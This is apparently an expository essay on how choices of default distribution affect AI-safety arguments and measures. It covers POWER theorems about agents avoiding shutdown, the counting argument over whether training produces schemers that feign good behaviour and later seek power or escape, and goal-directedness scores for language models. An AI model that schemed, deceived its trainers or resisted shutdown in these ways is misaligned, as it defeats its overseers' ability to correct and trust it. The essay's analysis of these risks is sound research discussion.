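State A has more POWER in two of the three versions. Versions that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour A, and we can prove this by swapping the two states. If we exchange their labels, "stay shut down forever" becomes "stay at A forever", which a robot at A can do. So if a distribution gives shutdown more POWER, exchanging the two states' rewards gives A more POWER, because A can then earn everything that shutdown could earn before. Each version that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours A.

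A related theorem shows that, under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most optimal policies avoid it. However, an action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions. In one of the paper's environments with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

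### The indifference that remains

"Most" still means counting every permuted version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some versions likelier than others. Suppose the designers want a robot that accepts shutdown, and we average POWER over the rows of the table, weighting each row by its probability. Shutdown has the higher average POWER once the first row's probability exceeds 72%. The theorem is still true, but we can infer little about this robot from its two-to-one majority.

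The count also depends on how the states are listed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. With enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Under independent uniform rewards, nine linked states have a POWER of 0.9. If this result is right, adding such states is an easy way to make agents harmless. One could object that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but that means rejecting the counting of states, which is also the reason for thinking that agents avoid shutdown.

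The reply seems right to me as a modelling choice, since near-identical states should have nearly equal rewards, which brings the POWER of Dreamland back to about 0.5. But this requires judging which differences between states a goal is likely to depend on.

We can't get that judgement from the permutations, so choosing which states to list raises the same problem that choosing a description raised for the principle of indifference.

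Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, derives the symmetry from ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, swapping the utilities of two outcomes should give an equally likely set of goals. Tarsney also assumes that no range of utilities is ruled out and that the agent almost certainly cares about something, but not that utilities are uniformly distributed or independent. Each option corresponds to the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could still bring about after choosing it.

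If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. The proof of this doesn't use the symmetry. Indifference matters only when the options lead to different things, and then it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, plus an extra lottery with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents go down if they prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, which half of them do. The extra lottery attracts only agents who would have gone down anyway, so agents are no more likely to choose the larger set of options. Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

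Even if most possible goals favour a behaviour, a particular agent may not show it. For example, an agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, even if most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else. To predict how a trained system will behave, an evaluator needs to know how likely training is to produce different goals.

### The counting argument for scheming

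In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for goals that extend beyond the training episode. According to the counting argument, this is likely because so many goals lead to scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming gets a high reward only if it wants gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since any of these goals may give it a reason to collect coins for now. On this argument, there are "more" schemers among the models that score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

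Carlsmith notes that the argument needs a measure over goals, because the number of possible goals may be infinite. He doesn't endorse the strict version, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. For example, we might want to guess where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If each restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91% chance he ate Chinese food. If each cuisine is equally likely, the chance is 50%, which may be more sensible if Bob chooses the cuisine first. Training might likewise favour a whole class of models.

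Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large majority of schemer goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each training step can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the difference, and a large training run may have a million.

Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model could also play along with training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but that motive is too specific to deserve the same attention.

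### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that both versions misuse the principle of indifference, and that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false, that networks will *overfit*, doing well on their training examples but failing on new ones. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, though there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 examples right can answer the other problems in any way, and the share of such functions that get even half of those problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Counting functions therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but in fact networks learn to add.

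Some possible networks fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained such networks. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and near chance on new ones. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5% on new data.

Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted principle of indifference, due to the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies only to whatever explains everything else. This principle would support the counting argument if a model had a separate slot for its goal whose contents explained its behaviour. They think that a model instead learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour. On that view, counting goals makes no more sense than counting functions. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming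 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody refutes the strict argument, but it doesn't justify such a low probability of scheming. Without the principle of indifference, a large number of schemer goals no longer makes scheming probable, but nothing makes it improbable either. Success on new examples doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model, because a schemer that wants to look useful also has to add correctly, including on problems it has never seen.

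### Weights from the training process

Defenders of the counting argument answered that one should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagined a network with a megabyte of memory, or about 8 million bits. If a table of memorized examples fills half of it, the other half can contain anything, which leaves 2 to the power of 4,000,000 possible settings. If a rule for addition needs only 8,000 bits, it leaves 2 to the power of 7,992,000. Networks that learn the rule therefore vastly outnumber those that memorize, so the count predicts what happens in practice.

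The same weighting can favour schemers. Specifying a goal such as helpfulness takes bits, while leaving the goal to chance takes none. If helpfulness takes 100 bits to specify, schemers are favoured by Carlsmith's ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. But Carlsmith points out that a capable model must already understand what its developers want, so training only has to direct the model toward a concept it has. Picking one of 10,000 equally accessible concepts takes 13.3 bits, which reduces the ratio to 10,000 to 1. In the toy example, 14 training steps would cancel that.

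A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and keep its real aims separate from the ones it displays, which takes computation that could have gone toward earning more reward in training. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. That tendency can't be decisive, since a useful model already has to respond to small changes, such as a "not" in a request. There is no agreement on how much weight each of these considerations deserves, so they can't yet be combined into a probability of scheming.

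Experiments on simple agents show that the goals an agent learns depend heavily on its training data. In one experiment, cited by a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent trained on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a few percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless stranger goals would also have fit the new data. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the result can't show which of two goals training selects when both lead a capable model to behave well.

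In an example Thorstad offers, GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research and explained why this would be wrong. Thorstad takes such answers as a sign that capable models don't pursue badly specified goals as literally as older systems did. The answers are good evidence of the model's understanding but weaker evidence of its goals because, as Thorstad also says, a system that aimed to disempower people would have no reason to announce it.

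*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then Xs are much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. For trained models, nearly all the disagreement is about whether there is such a reason. Parameter settings are at least something that training acts on, but a count over them is a defensible default only if someone shows that training selects settings roughly in proportion to their number.

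### Random auxiliary goals

Designers who use attainable utility preservation choose a distribution over goals deliberately. They hope that keeping the agent able to pursue its auxiliary goals will also keep it able to pursue the goal they should have given it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in gridworlds the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary rewards were randomly generated and so contained no information about the correct goal. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules.

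So the auxiliary goals needn't resemble the true one, at least in these worlds. But the way a designer draws them can change which side effects cost most. Take the room with three vases, where each break halves the number of arrangements the robot can still reach, from eight to four, two and one. Suppose the robot is patient enough that only the best reachable arrangement matters. The average penalty for a break is then the resulting loss of POWER, and its share of the total for all three is:

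| Break | Rewards uniform from 0 to 1 | Reward of 1 with probability 1/100, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First vase | 23% | 56% |
| Second vase | 34% | 29% |
| Third vase | 43% | 15% |

The last vase accounts for the largest loss when rewards are uniform, because several good arrangements remain until then. If rewards are rare, the first vase does, since each lost arrangement might have been the only valuable one. The second column nearly matches the split under undiscounted relative reachability (57%, 29% and 14%).

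Adding irrelevant details to the description of the room also changes the penalties. If the description includes a lamp that the robot can always switch on or off, every arrangement becomes two states, and under uniform rewards the penalty for the first vase falls from 0.089 to 0.052. Raising the penalty weight by 70% restores the original penalty for the first vase, but the penalty for the third is then 36% higher than it was without the lamp.

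## Maximum entropy and random behaviour as defaults

A uniform default leaves out what an evaluator knows about how outcomes usually turn out, such as their average. In 1957 Jaynes proposed a way to include such knowledge. Under the *principle of maximum entropy*, the evaluator adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, or *constraints*. *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2024) explains that this distribution is chosen because it is the least committal about what the evidence leaves open. If there are finitely many outcomes and no constraints, the principle gives the uniform distribution.

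An agent that picks every action uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy. Several measures of how strongly an agent pursues a goal use such an agent as their zero point.

### Jaynes's die

Suppose a die has averaged 4.5 over many rolls instead of the usual 3.5, and we know nothing else about it. Jaynes asked what probability each face should have on the next roll. The answer has the form

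p(i) = exp(λi) / Z

where Z makes the six probabilities add up to 1 and λ is the number that makes the average 4.5.

To see that no other distribution has more entropy, let q be any distribution with an average of 4.5. The logarithm of p(i) is λi − ln Z, so its average depends only on the average of i, which is 4.5 under both p and q. The KL divergence of q from p therefore simplifies to

KL(q ‖ p) = entropy of p − entropy of q.

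KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so p has more entropy than every other candidate. The same argument works for the average of any other quantity f(x), and gives probabilities proportional to exp(λf(x)).

For the die, λ is 0.37, which makes each face 1.45 times as likely as the one before:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
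| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

Someone who wants a six and gets one scores 1.5 bits of optimization power against the maximum entropy default for a die known to average 4.5. A uniform default would give them 2.6 bits, about one of which would be credit for the die's existing bias. Known constraints therefore belong in the baseline, but only if they would hold without the agent. If the agent loaded the die, the evaluator should compare the result with a fair die, because the agent caused the bias.

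The average alone doesn't determine the probability of a six. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5, and so does one that shows a six 70% of the time and a one otherwise. Without the maximum entropy principle, the score for a six could be anything from 0.5 bits upward.

One argument for choosing the distribution with the highest entropy is that it corresponds to the largest number of possible histories. In 1,000 rolls, about 2 to the power of 2,300 sequences have the frequencies in the table, but only about 2 to the power of 1,000 have half fours and half fives. This argument assumes that all sequences are equally likely, in which case nearly all those averaging 4.5 would look like the table. That assumption holds only for independent rolls of a fair die, and a die that keeps averaging 4.5 is almost certainly not fair. The table is a reasonable stopgap for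 an evaluator who has only the average, but one who still has the record of the rolls should count how often each number came up.

### Continuous outcomes and background measures

For continuous outcomes, the obvious formula for entropy replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The maximum-entropy distribution then depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome, as in the cube factory. Suppose a 100-kilometre drive takes between one and two hours. The chance of arriving within an hour and a half is 1/2 if the evaluator maximizes the entropy of the travel time, but 2/3 if they maximize the entropy of the average speed.

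Jaynes's remedy was to add a *background measure* m(x), which says how densely the possibilities lie around each value, and to maximize

−∫ p(x) log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx.

The entropy of p relative to a background m stays the same when the evaluator switches variables from time to speed, as long as m is converted too. If m is a probability distribution, this entropy is minus the KL divergence of p from m. Without constraints, it is largest at p = m, so maximizing it gives back the background the evaluator chose. With a constraint on the average of f, the maximizing p is proportional to m(x)·exp(λf(x)). The formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty is the same, with m as the reference policy.

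The choice of background still affects the score after a constraint is added. Suppose a robot throws balls at a mark on the floor. Without aiming, its throws land 10 cm from the mark on average, and the evaluator wants to score a throw that lands within 5 cm. The default is the maximum entropy distribution with that 10 cm average. If the background is uniform over distances, the default chance of landing within 5 cm is 39% and the throw scores 1.3 bits. If the background is uniform over the area of the floor, the chance is 26% and the score is 1.9 bits, because there is less room close to the mark. The second background seems better here, but only because we know the balls land on a two-dimensional surface.

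For separate outcomes, the maximum-entropy answer also depends on a background choice, which is how the outcomes are listed. In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that splitting outcomes can change the answer even when the known constraint holds before and after the split. Take a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, that averages 2.5. Maximum entropy gives 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 12%, 27% and 62%. If the evaluator notices that the die can show a 2 in two slightly different positions and lists them separately, the total probability of a 2 rises to 37.5% and the probability of a 3 falls to about 56%, while the average stays at 2.5.

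### What happens when the average is news

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes. It uses an ordinary rule of probability. If someone is about to learn one of several facts, the probability they now give an event must be the average of the probabilities they would give it after learning each fact, weighted by how likely they think each fact is.

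Maximum entropy conflicts with this rule. Before learning anything about the three-sided die, the evaluator assigns a probability of 1/3 to rolling a 2. If they learn that the average is 2.5, this probability falls to 27%, and an average of 1.5 has the same effect. An average of exactly 2 leaves it at 1/3, and no average raises it. So 1/3 is too high unless the evaluator is certain, before having any evidence, that the average is 2. In the physical systems that Friedman and Shimony had in mind, where energy levels take the place of the die's sides, this is like being certain that the surroundings have infinite temperature.

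This result is odd for measuring optimization, because the evaluator knows in advance that learning the average can't lower the score for getting a 2 and will probably raise it. That score is 1.58 bits before the evaluator learns the average and 1.90 bits if the average turns out to be 2.5.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that this shows consistency with Bayes's theorem, not a conflict. They argued that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "there is no reason to prefer one outcome to another" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the first statement describes evidence and the second describes a lack of it, so they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's principle.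 Moreover, the complaint was that the middle outcome's probability can go down but not up, rather than that the two distributions match.

In another defence, Gage and Hestenes argued that the evaluator's background knowledge does imply a definite average, because the uniform distribution has one, which is 2 for the three-sided die. Friedman agreed that this gives a present estimate, but pointed out that nobody should be certain such a tentative estimate is correct. If they were, no evidence could ever change an expected value. A long series of rolls would be bound to average close to 2 if the rolls were independent with uniform probabilities, but someone who knows nothing about the die shouldn't treat them as independent, because if the first thousand favour a 3, the next thousand probably will too.

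Friedman also considered evidence that only narrows the average to a range, which is all that finite data can do. Jaynes's principle then gives the uniform distribution if the range includes the midpoint, and otherwise uses the end of the range nearest to it. Evidence that a six-sided die averages between 4.5 and 5.5 would therefore have the same effect as learning that it averages exactly 4.5. The conflict remains unless the evaluator is sure beforehand that the range will include the midpoint. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected a further defence by Hobson. Seidenfeld later built on the objection, showing that no Bayesian model in which the order of the rolls is irrelevant reproduces Jaynes's predictions for the die.

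A defender can still say that the average is a condition for setting up the probabilities, not something one learns like the result of a roll, so the distributions before and after needn't fit together by Bayes's theorem. That removes the contradiction, but then the principle is no longer a guide to revising a default as evidence comes in. *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (Neapolitan and Jiang, 2014) similarly argues that using the principle in place of Bayes's theorem often works well but in some cases gives results that seem unacceptable. Friedman seems to have the better argument. The problem for baselines is limited, though, because an evaluator can set a default once, from facts about the world without the agent, and leave it unchanged. An evaluator who expects to learn more should start with probabilities for the different ways the die might be loaded and update those.

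### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies maximum entropy to behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. Applying this view requires predicting how a system with a given goal would behave, even if it isn't very good at pursuing that goal.

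For each level of expected utility that some policy achieves, they take the policy with the highest entropy. By the same derivation as for the die, an agent with a single decision then chooses action a in situation s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β · expected utility of a in s) / Z.

Such a policy is *softly optimal*. If β is 0, the agent acts at random. As β rises, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The evaluator finds the β whose policy best predicts the agent's actual choices, then compares its predictions with those of a uniform guess:

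goal-directedness = average of Σ [ log π(action taken) − log(1/number of actions) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese either on its left or on its right, and moves toward it 80% of the time. Obtaining the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the most that a choice between two actions allows. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

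The measure depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour, not just on how far the behaviour is from random. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, has a KL divergence of 1 bit from a random mouse. But it reaches the cheese only half the time, so the cheese doesn't help predict its choices and its score is 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, because wanting to avoid the cheese predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an evaluator who doesn't want avoidance to count as a positive score can give such scores a minus sign.

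Doubling all the utilities makes no difference, since the best β halves. An older method puts the utility function directly into the formula with β fixed at 1, so a mouse seems more goal-directed toward the doubled utility than toward the original.

They tested the measure in a gridworld of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent has to reach a goal along the top row without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it upward. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time, first for the actual reward and then for whichever utility function a small neural network found to fit best. The scores are in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits:

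| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that values only those squares predicts its path better than one that values all the goal squares. In principle the second column can't be lower than the first. It is lower in the top row because the search for a utility function guarantees only a lower limit on the true value.

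The score also depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes. A policy that took a random action 10% of the time and the best action otherwise scored only 2.4 for the actual reward. One likely reason is that maximum entropy models an imperfect agent as softly optimal, so it expects serious mistakes to be much rarer than minor ones, whereas a random action may just as easily send the agent over the cliff.

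The choice of variables matters even more. If the evaluator allows goals about an agent's own actions, any agent that always responds the same way to the same situation can get the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly what it does predicts its behaviour perfectly. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. If the evaluator leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend interpreting the score as how much evidence the chosen variables provide for a goal.

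### Language models stacking blocks

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. To separate motivation from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

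An agent scores 0 if it does no better than random and 1 if it does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well.

They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded, in a simulated world with three to five blocks. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.
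- **Cognitive effort.** Given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- **Planning and execution.** Build those two towers step by step, while 20% of actions go wrong and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes appear as a distraction.
- **Combination.** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested it on the parts separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that makes errors of that size but otherwise uses its estimates as well as possible.

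Most of the models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Nine measurements per block would have cut the typical error to a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

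The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by results. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect when it only had to build a specified tower, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Long conversations don't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation.

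These results support the claim that the score measures something other than ability, but it is less certain that it measures motivation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal.

### Adding useless actions

Both measures use random behaviour as zero, and how well random behaviour does depends on which actions are available. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on a task where the maximum is 1.0. If random play scores 0.5, the agent's normalized score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. If many actions that do nothing are then added, random play wastes most of its turns and may score only 0.1. The agent ignores the new actions and still scores 0.8, but its normalized score rises to 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

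This can even change which of two agents seems more goal-directed. Let agent B be less able, so that it gets 0.6 out of a possible 0.7:

| Random play earns | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Agent A scores higher in the first row and agent B in the second, although neither has changed its behaviour. Two agents with the same abilities would keep their order, because a new zero point shifts and rescales both scores in the same way.

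The maximum-entropy measure has the same weakness. If the mouse gains two extra actions that never obtain the cheese and that it never takes, such as spinning on the spot and sitting still, its behaviour doesn't change. But its score rises from 0.28 to 0.96 bits, because a uniform guess among four actions predicts that behaviour poorly. The highest possible score also rises, from 1 bit to 2, but dividing by it doesn't solve the problem, since the mouse's score still goes from 28% of the maximum to 48%.

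Everitt and colleagues define the zero point as a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, but the simulations for their language model experiments pick random blocks or a random finished arrangement. Suppose three blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall, and a model that could build the best two-block tower, 18 cm, averages 17 cm. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 cm on average, so the model scores 0.5. An agent that issued random commands might never finish a tower. If that counts as a height of zero, the same model scores 0.94.

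Another option is to compare the agent only with an optimal one, without a zero point. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that moved through grids toward a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids grew larger and had more walls. But chance still affects this share. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four directions are optimal, so a random agent chooses an optimal move half the time. In a maze with a single route, it does so a quarter of the time. Some of the decline with added walls may therefore reflect fewer lucky moves rather than weaker pursuit of the goal.

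Another of their tests avoids this by using a matched comparison instead of random play. They put a useless key on one of two equally short routes and compared the model's behaviour on the same grid with and without the key. When the key was present, the model picked it up in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 75% when it was absent. Adding buttons that do nothing would not affect that comparison unless the model pressed them.

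### Relative or arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general claim, that nobody can determine whether a system has agency at all without first choosing a *reference frame*. They take agency to require four things, and argue that each depends on a prior commitment:

- The system needs a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person.
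- It must be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Which parts of a causal model meet this condition depends on the variables in the model.
- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as wanting the room at 20°, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Excluding such goals takes an extra principle, such as maximum entropy or simplicity.
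- It must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to these commitments and call the commitments arbitrary. The examples support the first conclusion better than the second. Speed is also relative. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Similarly, a reader who knows the actual, best and random results can recalculate the normalized score for another zero point.

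A commitment is arbitrary only if there is also no good reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Abel and colleagues leave open whether the choice of frame meets this condition. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive power as a candidate.

By Dennett's standard of predictive power, the better frame for the mouse is the one that lists only two actions. With that list, the best softly optimal policy predicts the mouse's moves with an average surprise of 0.72 bits. Adding the two useless actions raises the average surprise to 1.04 bits, because the policy reserves some probability for spinning and sitting still. The goal-directedness score is nevertheless higher for the longer list, because it measures improvement over a uniform guess, and the useless actions worsen that guess more than they worsen the policy's predictions. An evaluator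 who wants to choose a frame by predictive power should therefore compare average surprise rather than goal-directedness scores.

For the blocks, the choice of zero point depends on the question. To find out whether a model measured carefully, an evaluator should compare its tower with one made of random blocks, so that the model gets no credit for merely finishing. To find out whether the model does anything useful with its commands, an evaluator could reasonably start from random commands. Neither choice is arbitrary, because each suits its question. When two zero points suit the same question equally well, the exact score depends on an arbitrary choice. An evaluator should then rely only on comparisons that come out the same under both, which rules out the comparison between agents A and B.

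## Jeffreys priors and reference priors

For a continuous outcome, the maximum entropy default depends on a background measure that the evaluator has to supply. Bayesian statisticians have a similar problem, since they need a prior for any quantity they want to estimate. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, reviewed the rules proposed for producing priors mechanically and found that many of them trace back to the work of the physicist Harold Jeffreys. In 1946, Jeffreys proposed deriving the prior from the experiment that will measure the quantity.

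### Jeffreys's rule

Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task with an unknown probability θ. Some differences in θ are easier to detect than others. Telling 0.98 from 0.99 takes fewer trials than telling 0.50 from 0.51, because one system fails twice as often as the other. *Fisher information* measures how easy such differences are to detect. One takes the logarithm of the probability of a result x, finds its slope as θ changes, squares the slope and averages over the possible results:

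I(θ) = average of (d log p(x | θ) / dθ)²

For a single trial, the slope is 1/θ after a success and −1/(1 − θ) after a failure, so the average squared slope, I(θ), is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is 4 when θ is 0.5 and about 101 when θ is 0.99. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of I(θ), so the density at 0.99 is about five times that at 0.5.

The square root is there to make the rule independent of how someone describes the system. Let φ be another description, such as the chance θ² of succeeding twice in a row. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ times dθ/dφ. Squaring, averaging and taking the root gives

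√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|

which is also the standard formula for converting a probability density from θ to φ. Applying Jeffreys's rule to φ therefore gives the same probabilities as applying it to θ and converting the result. The uniform prior fails this test, as it did for the iron cubes.

Suppose an evaluator wants to score the optimization that brought the system to a success rate of 0.9 or more, and uses one of these priors as the default distribution for unoptimized systems. Under Jeffreys's prior, the probability of a success rate of at least x is 1 − (2/π)·arcsin √x.

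| Default distribution | Chance of 0.9 or more | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the success rate | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| Uniform over the chance of two successes in a row | 19% | 2.4 bits |
| Jeffreys's prior, with either description | 20% | 2.3 bits |

### Leaving the most for the data to teach

*Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference* (Bernardo, 1979) derives similar priors from a different idea. A *reference prior* (unrelated to a reference policy) is the prior that we expect the data to change the most. The expected change is the KL divergence of the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, from the prior, averaged over the data that might be observed.

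Maximizing this for a single trial gives an absurd answer. The best prior then says that the system either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability, because one trial settles the matter and teaches a full bit. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment without limit:

| Prior for θ | Expected from 1 trial | Expected from 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |
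| Uniform | 0.28 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Jeffreys's | 0.44 bits | 4.6 bits |

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made the idea rigorous. The expected information usually grows to infinity with the number of repetitions, so they require only that no other prior yield more of it in the limit. They also prove that re-expressing the parameter doesn't change the reference prior. If there is one continuous unknown and its posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. If the unknown has finitely many possible values, the reference prior is uniform. The Jeffreys and reference priors can differ when the unknown determines which results are possible, as when readings are uniform between θ and θ².

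### The plan of the experiment

Both priors depend on when the experimenter plans to stop testing. The prior in the tables assumes a fixed number of trials. If the experimenter instead plans to continue until the system has succeeded r times, the expected number of trials is r/θ. The Fisher information is then r/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which gives more weight to low success rates.

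In *The Renegade Subjectivist*, Sprenger (2012) considers an experiment in which the tenth success comes on the hundredth trial. The experimenter could have planned either to run 100 trials or to stop at ten successes. Using the Jeffreys prior for each plan, the posterior mean of the success rate is 10.40% under the first and 9.95% under the second. This difference violates the *likelihood principle*, by which results with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusions. Kass and Wasserman note that if an analyst has one batch of trials from each plan, the answer also depends on which batch the analyst processes first.

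The estimates differ only slightly, but a baseline has no data to shrink the difference. An evaluator who follows the rule would have to change the default because of a decision about when to stop testing, even though that decision doesn't affect how well unoptimized systems perform.

### The quantity of interest

With several unknowns, the reference prior also depends on which of them the experimenter cares about. Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior whichever one that is, but it can do badly. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give an example with 1,000 possible outcomes and three observations, two of outcome 240 and one of outcome 876. Jeffreys's prior in effect adds half an observation of every outcome, 500 in total, so the two outcomes that occurred get a combined probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%. Berger, Bernardo and Sun know of no problem with several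 unknowns in which they would recommend Jeffreys's prior.

A reference prior designed for one outcome's probability does better on that outcome. Outcome 240 gets an average estimate of 62.5% and outcome 876 gets 37.5%. But each of the 998 outcomes that never occurred gets 12.5% from its own reference prior, so the estimates add up to almost 126 instead of 1. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only one estimate, but the estimates together can't serve as a default distribution.

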